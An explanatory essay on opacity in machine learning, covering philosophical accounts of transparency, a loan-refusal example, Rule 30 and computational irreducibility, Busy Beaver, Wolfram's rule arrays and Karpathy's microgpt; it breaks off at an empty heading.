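# Opacity in machine learning: how simple code produces results that are hard to explain

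## What can be opaque in a computer system, and to whom

A system is opaque to a person who cannot understand its workings or its results. People encounter opacity in software that scores loan applications or calculates benefits, and scientists encounter it in their own simulations. Complicated code is one cause, but even when a program is a page long and a competent reader can follow every line, it can be impossible for anyone to explain why it returned a particular answer. The answer may depend on numbers that no person wrote, or on records that an organisation keeps private.

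Source code is the set of instructions that people write. Some systems use only hand-written decision rules, such as "refuse anyone under 18", and learn nothing from data. In machine learning, people write a learning program, which is source code that adjusts a set of numbers to fit data. Training produces a learned model, a fixed calculation whose behaviour depends on those numbers. Training, not a person, sets these numbers, which are called the model's parameters or weights. The term "the algorithm" tends to blur the difference between the learning program and the learned model. Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* that a machine learning system contains at least two algorithms: one guides the learning, and the other is what the learning produces.

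### One refused loan, layer by layer

Whether a system is interpretable depends on who is trying to interpret it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (Tomsett, Braines and colleagues, 2018) models the people around a machine learning system on this basis, and one of its scenarios is a loan application. In an invented version of that scenario, a lender's software estimates a 31 per cent chance that an applicant will default. The lender's ceiling is 25 per cent, so it refuses her by letter. The developers created the system, an employee at the counter operates it, and senior staff set the ceiling. Earlier borrowers supplied the data, mostly without knowing it. A regulator or an ombudsman may later examine the whole process. The applicant is the affected person, meaning someone about whom others use a system's result and who usually neither built nor chose the system.

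The learning program might be a few hundred lines long. It takes the record of an earlier loan, computes a prediction from the current parameters, compares the prediction with what the borrower did, and shifts each parameter slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this many thousands of times. Any competent programmer can follow the code, and Duede and Davey (2024) note in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that students in a first machine learning course often have to write the central step themselves. The program contains no rule about whom to refuse. The applicant normally could not obtain the program, and would need some training to read it.

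The data are the records of those earlier borrowers. Staff with access can read any single row, though hardly anyone will read all of them. Tomsett and colleagues note that if a borrower has her record deleted, a neural network (a learned model made of many small, connected arithmetic units) keeps the same weights until someone retrains it. Events before the data were recorded can also matter a great deal. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a model, from work by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. The association in the data was real, because hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively. If doctors had used the model to decide whom to treat first, patients with asthma would have lost the care that made them look safe. Someone reading the learning program would find no sign of this.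 A lender's records can mislead in the same way. If past staff lent to self-employed people only when they had a wealthy guarantor, the self-employed will look like very safe borrowers.

Suppose the learned model is a network with 50,000 parameters. The lender's engineers can print every one of them but cannot say what the 20,317th is for. Duede and Davey distinguish inspecting the weights, which anyone with the file can do, from surveying them, which nobody can do. Lenders need not use such a model. FICO, the American credit-scoring company, stated in a 2011 technical document that it trained its credit models by logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the sum into a probability. Lipton reports that FICO gave interpretability as a reason. A logistic regression model can be an interpretable model, meaning one small and simple enough for a person to follow from input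 to result, like a short rule list or a points table.

The single run that processed the applicant's own facts can also be opaque. It involves the figures the employee typed in, the version of the model in use that day and the machine it ran on. If the employee entered a monthly income in the box for yearly income, studying the code or the parameters will not explain the refusal. The employee sees only a score on a screen, but an engineer with the log might find the mistake in a minute.

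The applicant has the letter. If it contains reasons, they must come from something other than the network's output, which is just a number. One source is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the result without making the model itself readable. This may be a feature attribution, which assigns each input fact a number for its share of the result (her debts add nine percentage points to the estimated risk, and her long employment takes off four). It may also be a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the result to change (with debts lower by £4,000, she would have got the loan). Lipton warns that an explanation designed to placate its readers can be plausible but misleading.

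Whatever the law requires, the lender has a motive to disclose less. Tomsett and colleagues observe that an applicant who understands the system well may be able to game it. For example, a borrower can improve her debt ratio by requesting higher credit limits and spending the same amount, without becoming more able to repay.

### Readable code and explainable results

Code interpretability is how well a competent reader can say what the source code does, step by step. Output interpretability is how well someone can say why a particular input led to a particular result. Small examples show that a system can have either one without the other.

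The perceptron, which Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 if it does not. The calculation fits on one line of code. With three inputs (income, debts, late payments), a reader can follow the code and also say why a given applicant got a 0. With 3,000 inputs labeled "factor 1,882" and the like, and weights set by training, the reader can still say exactly what the same line of code does, but can explain a particular 0 only by saying that the sum of 3,000 products did not exceed the threshold. Lipton concludes that no family of models is inherently readable, because a linear model with enough inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

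Conversely, a program's results can be easy to explain even when its code is hard to understand. A program that sorts names alphabetically might have been repaired for thirty years by programmers who have since left. Nobody on the current staff can say how a given part of the code works, but anyone who knows the alphabet can explain why Adams comes before Baker. Creel allows for this combination, since a person can know the rules by which a program turns inputs into outputs without knowing how the code carries them out.

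Such an explanation is correct only if the program does what people believe it does. Creel describes how scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, ran the same model through two standard software packages and compared the results. The comparison revealed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about. Anyone who had used either package's published purpose to explain its results would have described a calculation slightly different from the one the software performed.

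### Three ways of dividing opacity

Jenna Burrell's article *How the Machine 'Thinks'* (2016) sorts opacity by its source. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), the sources she distinguishes are deliberate secrecy by companies or states, a lack of technical skill among people who do not write code, and machine learning operating at scale. Burrell attributes the third kind of opacity to a mismatch between training, which optimises in a very high number of dimensions (50,000 for the lender's network, one for each parameter), and the reasoning of people, who think on a much smaller scale and in terms that mean something to them.

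Her purpose was practical, since each source of opacity calls for a different remedy. A regulator with the power to demand files can end the lender's secrecy, and an expert can make up for the applicant's lack of skill. Neither measure resolves the mismatch, because the expert and even the lender's own engineers still have 50,000 numbers to interpret. Mann, Crook and colleagues (2023) likewise argue in *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* that no single strategy for making systems transparent is best in every case.

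Creel puts secrecy and lack of skill aside and deals only with opacity that troubles skilled people who have full access. She divides the matter by what there is to know:

- Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm as a whole, the high-level rules by which inputs become outputs. Code that people wrote by hand can lack it. Climate models grow over the years by the addition of sub-models, and programmers join these with local fixes that have no theoretical motivation, until the tidy algorithm in the documentation may no longer be the one that runs.
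- Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code realises the algorithm. Being able to read the lines is insufficient; a person must understand how they bring about the result together.
- Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, with its hardware and its data. Cosmic rays can flip bits in the electronics of a telescope carried by a balloon, and neither the algorithm nor the code would give any sign of it.

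Lipton distinguishes three kinds of transparency. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and parameters and work through every calculation behind the prediction in reasonable time. It has decomposability if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. On decomposability, he cautions that a weight can look meaningful but be fragile. For example, the association between vaccination and flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or weak immunity. The third kind, algorithmic transparency, exists when people understand the training procedure well enough to prove, for instance, that it will settle on a single solution.

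The table matches the layers of the loan refusal to Creel's and Lipton's kinds of transparency. It lists the data under run transparency because, in Creel's examples, run transparency reveals flaws in the training data.

| Layer | Creel | Lipton |
|---|---|---|
| Learning program | Functional and structural | Algorithmic transparency |
| Data | Run | No separate kind, though decomposability requires meaningful inputs |
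| Learned model | Functional and structural | Simulatability and decomposability |
| Single run | Run | No separate kind |
| Reasons in the letter | Functional, in part | Post-hoc explanation, which he keeps apart from transparency |

All three authors hold that "opaque" covers several conditions, and that some opacity remains even after full disclosure to a competent reader, but they classify the conditions differently. Only Burrell treats secrecy as a category, and only Creel's scheme has a natural place for the mistyped income. Creel and Lipton disagree about the reasons in the letter. Creel counts a good post-hoc explanation as a partial view of the algorithm at work in one decision, while Lipton treats it as useful information that often does not show how the model works. Terminology also varies. Lipton uses "algorithmic transparency" to refer to training, whereas Duede and Davey use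 it for what Creel calls functional transparency, including that of the trained model.

Creel also objects to simulatability as a test, because a person might trace one easy path through a program, such as the path to an error message, and understand nothing of the rest. She accepts that one may ask about a single prediction or about the whole model, as long as an answer to one isn't taken as an answer to the other. The applicant, for example, wants to know about her own path, while a regulator looking for discrimination needs to know about all of them.

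### Opaque to a person, at a time

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) recounts how Paul Humphreys brought the idea of epistemic opacity into philosophy through his work on computer simulations. Most writers quote the definition from his paper *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if X does not know, at t, all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes such knowledge impossible. What counts as relevant varies with the process and to some extent with the person. For example, mathematicians may disagree about whether a step in a proof is part of the justification or too trivial to state.

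On this definition, calling the lender's learning program opaque makes sense only if we say to whom. It is opaque to the applicant but transparent to the engineer who wrote it. Opacity can also change over time. A new engineer may find the program opaque on Monday but have read it by Friday. Humphreys, replying to critics who thought that simulation raised no new philosophical problems, conceded that the opacity between a model and its application would disappear if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that only a computer can handle today.

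He called most simulations essentially opaque because their computations are too fast and too complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand. Creel answers that speed does not matter, since even the simplest sum on a modern computer runs too fast to watch, yet anyone can check it afterwards. The obstacle is size, because checking a long computation line by line could take more than a lifetime. Even a reader who finished might not understand how the steps interact or how much each contributed to the result.

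Juan Durán and Nico Formanek later revised the definition so that a process is opaque to a person who cannot access and survey all the steps of the *justification*. *Deep opacity and AI* (2025) quotes both versions. The revised one comes closer to describing what the refused applicant lacks, because a printout of 50,000 multiplications would tell her more about the process but would not help her judge whether the refusal was sound.

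### Why training can be transparent and the trained model not

In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions match. The program checked 1,834 cases, ran for more than a month, and produced a proof too long for any mathematician to check by hand. Duede and Davey nevertheless class both its algorithm and its code as transparent. At any moment Appel and Haken could in principle have said which case the computer had reached and how it was checking it, because it was doing what they would have done, only faster.

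Duede and Davey then imagine a neural network in its place. A mathematician trains it on many graphs (points joined by lines, which stand for maps), some of which can be coloured with four colours and some of which cannot. It has never made a mistake in tests. She gives it the 1,834 cases, and a minute later it classifies them all as colourable. She knows exactly how she trained it. A standard procedure measured the error on each example and passed corrections back through the network to the weights. But she cannot say how the network evaluated even one graph, so she does not know what algorithm it carries out. In their view, the network's record may give her good evidence that the answer is right, but she still lacks the kind of justification that Appel and Haken had.

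The lender is in the same position. The learning program specifies how each parameter should change in response to an error, but not the parameters' final values. Those depend on the data and partly on chance, since training usually starts from random values and takes the examples in random order. Duede and Davey attribute the result's opacity to this error-driven and partly random process, together with the model's very large number of dimensions and its nonlinearity. In a nonlinear model, the effect of one input can depend on the values of the others. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* notes that philosophers have not settled which features of a deep network are enough to make it opaque.

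Duede and Davey's account of the trained model has a further difficulty. They infer that a network whose algorithm is unknown must also be structurally opaque, but Creel, whose terms they borrow, holds that each kind of transparency can occur without the others. She allows that someone with the weights and an input can trace the response of every unit in a small network, and so know in one sense how the code works, without learning why the classification succeeded.

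Other writers doubt that training is as transparent as Duede and Davey suggest. Lipton points out that one can prove that training a linear model will converge on a unique solution, whereas the methods for training deep networks work well in practice but nobody can guarantee in advance that they will work on a new problem. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "learning opacity" and argues that full access to the learning mechanism does not remove it. Humphreys came to a similar view in later work. According to *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), he held that people do not know the relevant details of how training updates a network and cannot tell how the finished network represents its subject.

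The two camps disagree less than their wording suggests, because they are addressing different questions. Duede and Davey are concerned with what the learning procedure does, and an engineer who reads the lender's learning program can say what it does to any parameter at any step. Their critics want to know why the procedure arrived at these 50,000 values and why these values predict defaults as well as they do, which the engineer can't learn from reading the program.

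## Rule 30, a one-line program whose output nobody can shortcut

On Duede and Davey's account, training is partly to blame for a network's opacity, but a system with no training at all can also produce results that resist explanation. Rule 30 has no data, no parameters and no secrets. It is a cellular automaton, which consists of a row of cells, each black or white (1 or 0), and a fixed rule that computes the next row from the current one. Stephen Wolfram, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes* (2019), recalls first seeing it almost forty years earlier and assuming that such a simple rule must produce a correspondingly simple pattern. The whole rule is one line:

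```
new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)
```

OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one of them is. A cell therefore takes the old colour of its left neighbour, reversed if the cell itself or its right neighbour was black. The rule's results for the eight possible neighbourhoods, from 111 down to 000, form the binary number 00011110. This is 30 in decimal, which gives the rule its name.

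### The first rows by hand

The usual starting row has a single black cell with white cells stretching away on both sides. Anyone with a pencil can produce the next four rows:

```
row 0          1
row 1        1 1 1
row 2      1 1 0 0 1
row 3    1 1 0 1 1 1 1
row 4  1 1 0 0 1 0 0 0 1
```

The middle cell of row 2, for example, has 1, 1, 1 above it. Centre OR right is 1, and 1 XOR 1 is 0, so the cell is 0. The middle cell of row 3 has 1, 0, 0 above it. Centre OR right is 0, and 1 XOR 0 is 1, so the cell is 1. The rows contain 1, 3, 3, 6 and 4 black cells, the same counts listed for the rule in MathWorld, an online mathematics encyclopedia. Read downwards, the centre column begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1.

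After 300 rows, the left side of the pattern shows diagonal stripes, and most of the rest looks random. In Wolfram's measurements of the first 100,000 rows, the boundary between the two regions drifts left by about a quarter of a cell per row. The disordered side also has some structure. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that at every row whose number is a power of two, a stretch of the starting row reappears on the right, and the automaton locally begins again. No one has yet found a usable pattern in the centre column, though.

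### Three questions about one column

In October 2019 Wolfram offered $10,000 for the answer to each of three questions about that column:

1. Does it ever become periodic, that is, settle into a cycle that repeats forever? It does not do so in the first billion steps.
2. Do black and white occur equally often in the long run? The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white ones.
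3. Does finding the nth cell take an effort at least proportional to n? Running the rule directly takes far more, since the number of cells to update grows with the square of n.

The counts under the second question look like those from a fair coin. A billion tosses typically miss an even split by something like 16,000, and the column misses it by 25,038, which is unremarkable. But no finite count can prove that the proportions approach an even split in the limit. Wolfram gives the example of a four-colour automaton whose centre column looks random for 251 steps and then stays the same colour for at least a million.

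None of the three questions had an accepted answer in September 2026. *Rule 30* (Das, 2022) announces an analytical solution to the first, but *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (Condrey, 2026) still treats it as unsolved. *Rule 30 Resolved* (2026), posted to an open repository, claims to derive the frequencies from a theory about energy and stability. The date matters more now because mathematicians using AI have recently been settling old problems at an unusual rate. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* counts hundreds of such solutions since September 2026.

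Mathematicians have obtained partial results by running the rule sideways. The colours of a cell, its right neighbour and the cell below it determine the colour of its left neighbour, so two adjacent columns determine everything to their left. Erica Jen used this in 1986 to show that no two columns can both become periodic. Suppose two adjacent columns repeated from some row onwards. Then every column to their left would repeat from the same row and with the same period. But a column far enough to the left stays white for more than a full period after that row and then turns black when the edge of the pattern reaches it, so it cannot be repeating with that period. Nobody has found a way to make Jen's argument work with only one column.

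Condrey rules out the simplest case, in which a single column eventually stays one colour. If a column stayed white from some row on, the sideways rule would force the cells to its left in that row to alternate endlessly between black and white. This cannot happen, because a pattern grown from one black cell has only finitely many black cells in any row. A similar argument rules out a column that stays black, though he acknowledges that Jen's results had already done so. No one has ruled out a repeating cycle of length two or more.

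Mathematicians know the answer to the second question for a different starting row. *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a theorem that if a fair coin decides every starting cell, each later cell is black with a probability of exactly one half. The paper's proof relies on the false lemma that a fair coin combined by XOR with *any* other bit remains fair (combined with itself, it always gives 0). The theorem is still correct, because flipping the starting cell n places to the left of a cell in row n always flips that cell, whatever the other starting cells are. The prize question starts from a single black cell, with no coins, so the theorem doesn't answer it.

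### Computational irreducibility, proved and conjectured

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it. The third prize question is in effect a request for a proof that Rule 30's centre column is computationally irreducible. The definition is informal, and Hervé Zwirn and Jean-Paul Delahaye, among others, have tried to make it exact by specifying what counts as following the same steps as the original process.

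Rule 90, a close relative of Rule 30, has a shortcut. It sets each cell to "left XOR right", using the neighbors in the row above, and from a single black cell it draws a nested pattern of triangles. A cell in row 1,000,000 can be found without computing the rows before it. Every route from the starting cell to the target has the same number of steps to the right, and the rest go left. The target is black exactly when the number of right steps, written in binary, has 1s only in places where the row number also has 1s. A million has twenty binary digits, so this takes twenty comparisons. In row 5 (binary 101), the cell reached by one step right (001) and four left is black, and the cell reached by two right (010) and three left is white.

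Rule 30 differs from Rule 90 only in using "centre OR right" where Rule 90 uses "right". *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows that, with this change, a machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them to read the binary digits of n, lowest first, and return the nth cell of the centre column. By comparison, a machine with two states can generate the Thue–Morse sequence, which never becomes periodic. The result does not rule out larger machines of this type or other kinds of shortcut.

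In 1965 Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved that some problems can be solved within a given time but not within a substantially shorter one. It is difficult to show that a particular simple system poses such a problem. The best-understood automaton of Rule 30's type is Rule 110, which Matthew Cook proved to be universal, meaning that with a suitable starting row it can carry out any computation that any computer can. *A repeating sequence of simple rules creates a universal computer* (2026) shows that even simpler rules can produce universality. Three mirror-symmetric rules applied in turn reproduce Rule 110, and they usually settle into doing so from a random start. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is universal.

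Even for Rule 110, irreducibility is partly conjecture. Turlough Neary and Damien Woods showed in 2006 that predicting it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve in a reasonable (polynomial) time, so if using many processors at once drastically sped up the prediction, it would do the same for all such problems. Most computer scientists expect that no such speed-up exists, but this is unproven and expectations of this sort can be wrong. Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* reports that OpenAI has released a manuscript claiming to disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely believed assumption that certain problems have no fast solution. The computer scientists who proposed the hypothesis are among those examining the claim. Wolfram's wider thesis, the Principle of Computational Equivalence, would make irreducibility common,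 but it is also a conjecture. It holds that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple is as sophisticated as any other.

### Halting, Rice's theorem and the fifth Busy Beaver

Some limits on predicting programs are theorems. The oldest derives from Alan Turing's work of 1936 and shows that no tool can correctly determine, for every program and every input, whether the program ever stops. Suppose such a tool existed. A programmer could then write a new program that takes the text of any program and uses the tool to check whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If the tool outputs yes, the new program loops forever, and if it outputs no, the new program stops. When the new program is given its own text, it does the opposite of what the tool predicted, which contradicts the assumption that the tool is always correct.

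Henry Gordon Rice extended the result in a 1953 paper. He proved that no general procedure can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, such as "never approves an applicant under 18", as long as some programs have the property and others don't. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out analyzing a particular program, and an auditor can often establish such a property for one lender's code, especially if the code has no loops. The theorem also doesn't answer Rule 30's prize questions, because they concern one fixed rule and one fixed starting row.

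The Busy Beaver problem, which Tibor Radó posed in 1962, shows how difficult individual cases can be. It concerns Turing machines, very simple theoretical computers that move along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. The problem is to find the machine that runs the longest among all those that have a given number of internal states, start on a blank tape and eventually stop. With five states and two symbols, a machine's entire program is a table of ten entries. In 1989, Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found one that runs for 47,176,870 steps. Proving that no five-state machine that stops runs longer meant showing that each of roughly 17 trillion possible machines either stops within that many steps or never stops. Grouping the machines reduced the number to examine to about 181 million, and an online collaboration, bbchallenge, completed a computer-checked proof in 2024.

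After 35 years of work the number is certain, and the champion's 47 million steps have a rather good explanation. At intervals during the run, the tape represents a whole number. If that number is 3k, the machine turns it into 5k + 6; if it is 3k + 1, into 5k + 9; and if it is 3k + 2, the machine stops. The sequence of fifteen numbers begins 0, 6, 16, 34, 64 and ends at 12,284, where the machine stops because 12,284 is two more than a multiple of three.

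### From "hard to predict" to "hard to explain"

The first of these descriptions does not imply the second, although people often move from one to the other without noticing. One counterexample is a map that Robert May made famous in the 1970s as a model of animal populations. It takes a number x between 0 and 1 and replaces it with 4x(1 − x). Starting from 0.2, it gives 0.64, then 0.9216, then about 0.289. A small error in the starting value roughly doubles at each step on average. Two starting values that are 0.0000001 apart therefore separate after about 23 steps, because 23 doublings multiply the gap by about 8.4 million, to 0.84, which is nearly the whole range.

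The error doubles because, if x is written as the square of the sine of an angle, each step of the map doubles the angle and any error in it. This also gives a formula for the nth value that skips the steps between. The map is fully explained, but a forecaster still cannot say where a measured starting value will be after fifty steps, because no measurement is precise enough. In Rule 30, by contrast, the starting row is known exactly, so every later cell is fully determined, but nobody has a formula for skipping ahead.

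Rule 30 also shows that a result can be easy to predict but hard to explain. From the counts of black and white cells so far, one can reasonably predict that about half of the next million cells in the centre column will be black, but no one can explain why.

Each individual cell has a complete explanation. The middle cell of row 4 is black because the three cells above it are 0, 1, 1. Each of those cells gets its colour from the three above it, and so on up to the single black cell at the start. The explanation leaves no number unexplained, and a child could check every step. For a black cell in row 1,000, however, it runs to about half a million cells. We lack a one-page explanation of why that cell is black, like the one that the row of fifteen numbers gives for the Busy Beaver champion.

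Rule 30 allows a perfect counterfactual explanation of each centre cell, but the explanation does not account for the cell's colour. Flipping a left neighbour always flips the result. It follows, by the argument Condrey uses to trace a difference diagonally across the pattern, that the centre cell in row n would have had the opposite colour if the starting cell n places to its left had been black. This is true of every row and both colours, so it doesn't explain why one cell is black and the next white.

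Rule 30's code is about as interpretable as code can be. Whether its output is interpretable depends on whether a complete derivation counts as an answer when it is too long to take in. Creel's point about long computations applies here, since a reader could check all half a million cells and still not understand the result.

### Weak emergence and coarser descriptions

The philosopher Mark Bedau named this situation in his paper *Weak Emergence* (1997). A large-scale state of a system is weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's small-scale rules and starting conditions, but only by simulation. Nothing mysterious is involved, since the local rules determine everything. In later work Bedau described such explanations as incompressible. By his definition, the colour of Rule 30's billionth centre cell is weakly emergent only if there is no shortcut to it, and nobody has proved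 that there is none.

In papers published in 2004 and 2006, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld responded to the pessimism about irreducible systems. They pointed out that people rarely want every detail of a physical system, and that a system that is unpredictable cell by cell may be predictable when described coarsely. They grouped neighbouring cells into blocks, gave each block a single colour, looked at the pattern only every few steps, and searched for a simple rule that the blocks follow exactly.

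Rule 146, which produces disorderly patterns from random starts, is one of their successes and is easy to check. Three black cells in a row can only come from five black cells in the row above. If we group the cells in threes, count a block as black only if all three of its cells are black, and look at every third row, then a block is black exactly when it and both of its neighbours were black three rows earlier. Solid regions of black blocks shrink from the edges at a steady rate, so we can predict when each will vanish without running Rule 146.

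Israeli and Goldenfeld found coarse rules of this kind for 240 of the 256 two-colour, nearest-neighbour automata. One of the 240 was Rule 110, so even a universal system, about which some questions are undecidable, can be predictable at a coarser level. They found none for Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 or for the mirrored and colour-reversed versions of those rules, which make up the other sixteen. They suspected this was because they had only enough computing power to search small blocks, and argued that coarse rules become easier to find as the blocks grow.

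A coarse description helps only people who want coarse facts. The coarse description of Rule 146 leaves out nearly everything about the pattern except its solid black regions. A scientist studying a gas may be satisfied with its temperature and pressure. But an applicant who was refused a loan wants an explanation of one output, the decision on her own application, and a regularity that covers thousands of borrowers may not explain it.

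### Wolfram's minimal models of machine learning

In *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024), Wolfram extends the argument to learned models. He replaces the neural network with what he calls a rule array, a grid in which each position applies one of two simple rules. The choice of rule at each position serves as a weight. To train the array, a program switches the rule at a random position, keeps the switch if the result is no further from the target, and otherwise undoes it.

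One of Wolfram's targets is a pattern, made with Rules 4 and 146, that starts from a single black cell and survives for exactly 50 rows. The procedure finds solutions easily, and different random runs find different ones. A person can solve the same problem by placing a single instance of the second rule in the right spot, and can see at once why it works. Random changes usually miss this solution and produce arrays that Wolfram says just happen to work. In another experiment, 50,000 random changes produced an array that approximates a stepped mathematical function, and again he could not identify a mechanism.

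He also trained arrays to compute Boolean functions, which turn a few 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. One of these functions was Rule 30's own one-line formula. The smallest arrays of AND and XOR that compute it show no obvious structure. An engineer can rewrite the formula as left XOR centre XOR right XOR (centre AND right) and lay these operations out on the grid. A reader who has the formula can follow the resulting array, but it is considerably larger.

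Wolfram concludes from such cases that machine learning typically finds pieces of complicated behaviour that happen to do what the training rewards, rather than building a structured mechanism. Simple programs can produce an enormous variety of such behaviour for it to draw on. In his view, people can trace every step of a trained system but should not expect a general explanation of why it works. He thinks that requiring learned models to be understandable would probably make them much less successful. But he also holds that every irreducible system contains pockets of reducibility, where simpler laws hold, and that a science of machine learning might be built on those pockets if they concern things people care about.

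The experiments support part of this by showing that random search can find working solutions that look unstructured even when a plain solution exists. The absence of an evident mechanism in a learned model therefore does not mean that the task required a complicated one. The stronger claim, that there is no mechanism to find, rests largely on how the arrays look when drawn. The Busy Beaver champion's ten-entry table looks equally arbitrary, and an analyst who had only watched it run might well have missed the arithmetic. Wolfram writes that training ends up using processes "we can expect to be computationally irreducible", but this expectation rests on the same unproved principle as before.

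His results also suggest that the training method matters. When he replaced random changes with the single best change at every step, starting from a uniform array, he got a slow but plainly mechanical solution to the lifetime problem. The same method got stuck on the harder task of approximating a function, so it is not a general remedy. The readable array for Rule 30's formula also suggests that the method matters, since it had to be larger to be understandable but was no less accurate. These small examples cannot settle whether the extra size would remain practical for a task such as recognising speech.

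Irreducibility is an odd explanation for a trained network's opacity. It concerns how the work of predicting a process grows with the number of steps. The lender's network from the loan example performs the same number of multiplications for every applicant and finishes in a fraction of a second, so nobody needs a shortcut to its answer. Its engineers lack a description of the calculation in terms that mean something to them, and such a description could exist whether or not there was a faster way to run the network.

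The most direct evidence against the general claim is that researchers have worked out in detail how some small trained networks produce their results. Wolfram can reply that these are pockets of reducibility, which his account permits. But if every mechanism researchers find counts as a pocket, no finding could count against the claim without some estimate of how large and common the pockets are.

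## microgpt, 200 readable lines that produce 4,192 unexplained numbers

Unlike Wolfram's rule arrays, which imitate machine learning, microgpt is an actual language model, though a very small one. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published *microgpt* in February 2026 as a single file of 200 lines of Python. It trains a GPT, the type of network behind ChatGPT, on a list of names and then uses it to generate more names. The file uses no machine learning library, so a reader can see the whole method. Training takes about a minute on a laptop and produces a model with 4,192 parameters.

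### The parts of the file

The data are 32,033 names, one per line, which the program shuffles.

The tokeniser turns text into whole numbers. It collects every distinct character in the data, here the 26 lower-case letters, and numbers them from 0 to 25. Number 26 is a marker that goes at both ends of every name, so "emma" becomes 26, 4, 12, 12, 0, 26. The numbers are only labels, so their size has no meaning.

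Automatic differentiation works out how much the final result of a calculation would change if any number in it changed slightly. For each number, the program records which numbers produced it and how strongly each one affects it. The program then starts from the final result and multiplies these effects along every path back. Karpathy's example is a × b + a, with a = 2 and b = 3. The slope for a is 4, because a counts three times through the product and once on its own, so raising a by 0.001 raises the result by 0.004.

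The network takes a character and its position, together with stored results for the characters before it, and computes a score for each of the 27 symbols that could come next. It does this in four stages:

1. It looks up 16 numbers for the character and 16 for the position, and adds them in pairs. These lists of numbers are called embeddings.
2. In the attention stage, four "heads" compare the current character with itself and with each earlier one, and mix in numbers from each according to how well it matches. This is the only stage at which earlier characters can affect the result.
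3. A feed-forward layer expands the 16 numbers to 64, sets the negative ones to zero and reduces them to 16 again.
4. An output layer turns the 16 numbers into 27 scores. A function called softmax then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

Every parameter belongs to one of these stages:

| Part | Size | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 27 symbols × 16 | 432 |
| Position embeddings | 16 positions × 16 | 256 |
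| Attention | four grids of 16 × 16 | 1,024 |
| Feed-forward layer | 16 × 64 and 64 × 16 | 2,048 |
| Output layer | 27 symbols × 16 | 432 |
| Total | | 4,192 |

The optimiser, a standard method called Adam, changes the parameters. The training loop applies it 1,000 times, using one name each time. The parameters then stay fixed, and the sampling code generates twenty names, drawing one character at a time.

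### How names turn into parameters

The program begins by giving every parameter a small random value. It then works through 1,000 names, about 3 per cent of the list. For each name it computes a loss, which measures how badly the network predicted the name's characters:

```
loss = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ)
```

Each p is the probability the network gave to the character that actually came next, and n is the number of predictions. The name "emma" requires five predictions: e after the opening marker, m after "e", m after "em", a after "emm", and the closing marker after "emma". A probability of 1 adds nothing to the loss, and a probability close to 0 adds a lot.

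Before training, the parameters are so small that the 27 scores are nearly equal. Each symbol therefore has a probability of roughly 1/27, and the loss is close to −ln(1/27), or about 3.30. The first loss in Karpathy's run is 3.3660.

Automatic differentiation then gives the slope of the loss for every parameter. For a single prediction, the slope for the correct symbol's score is p − 1, and for every other symbol's score it is p, where p is the probability the network gave that symbol. To reduce the loss, the program has to raise the correct symbol's score and lower the other 26, especially any that wrongly received a high probability. The chain of multiplications carries these slopes back through the network to the parameters.

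For each parameter θ with slope g, Adam keeps a running average m of recent slopes and another, v, of recent squared slopes. At step t it computes:

```
m ← 0.85 m + 0.15 g
v ← 0.99 v + 0.01 g²
θ ← θ − η × [m / (1 − 0.85ᵗ)] / [√(v / (1 − 0.99ᵗ)) + 0.00000001]
```

The step size η starts at 0.01 and falls steadily towards zero. The terms 1 − 0.85ᵗ and 1 − 0.99ᵗ correct for both averages starting at zero. At the first step, the fraction reduces to g divided by its absolute value, so nearly every parameter with a nonzero slope moves by almost exactly 0.01, up or down. Later, a parameter whose slopes keep the same sign moves further than one whose slopes keep changing sign.

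Training uses each name only to shift thousands of numbers slightly, and the next name shifts most of them again. An engineer could log every change to one parameter and fully account for its final value. But the size of each change depended on the other 4,191 values at that moment. The log would not show what the parameter is for, just as the half-million-cell derivation in Rule 30 does not show why a cell is black.

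Karpathy reports a final loss of around 2.37. This corresponds to a probability of about 0.093 for the correct symbol, roughly the same as guessing among 11 equally likely symbols instead of 27. A programmer who writes as Kartones ran a reorganised copy with the same settings and, in *Learning LLMs Through MicroGPT*, reports a last printed loss of 2.6497, equivalent to about 14 symbols. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because each loss printed by Karpathy's file covers only the name used in that step. Over his first 13 steps, the loss ranges from 2.80 to 3.42, so an unusual name in the final step can easily account for the difference between the two results.

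### Why "kar" became "karia"

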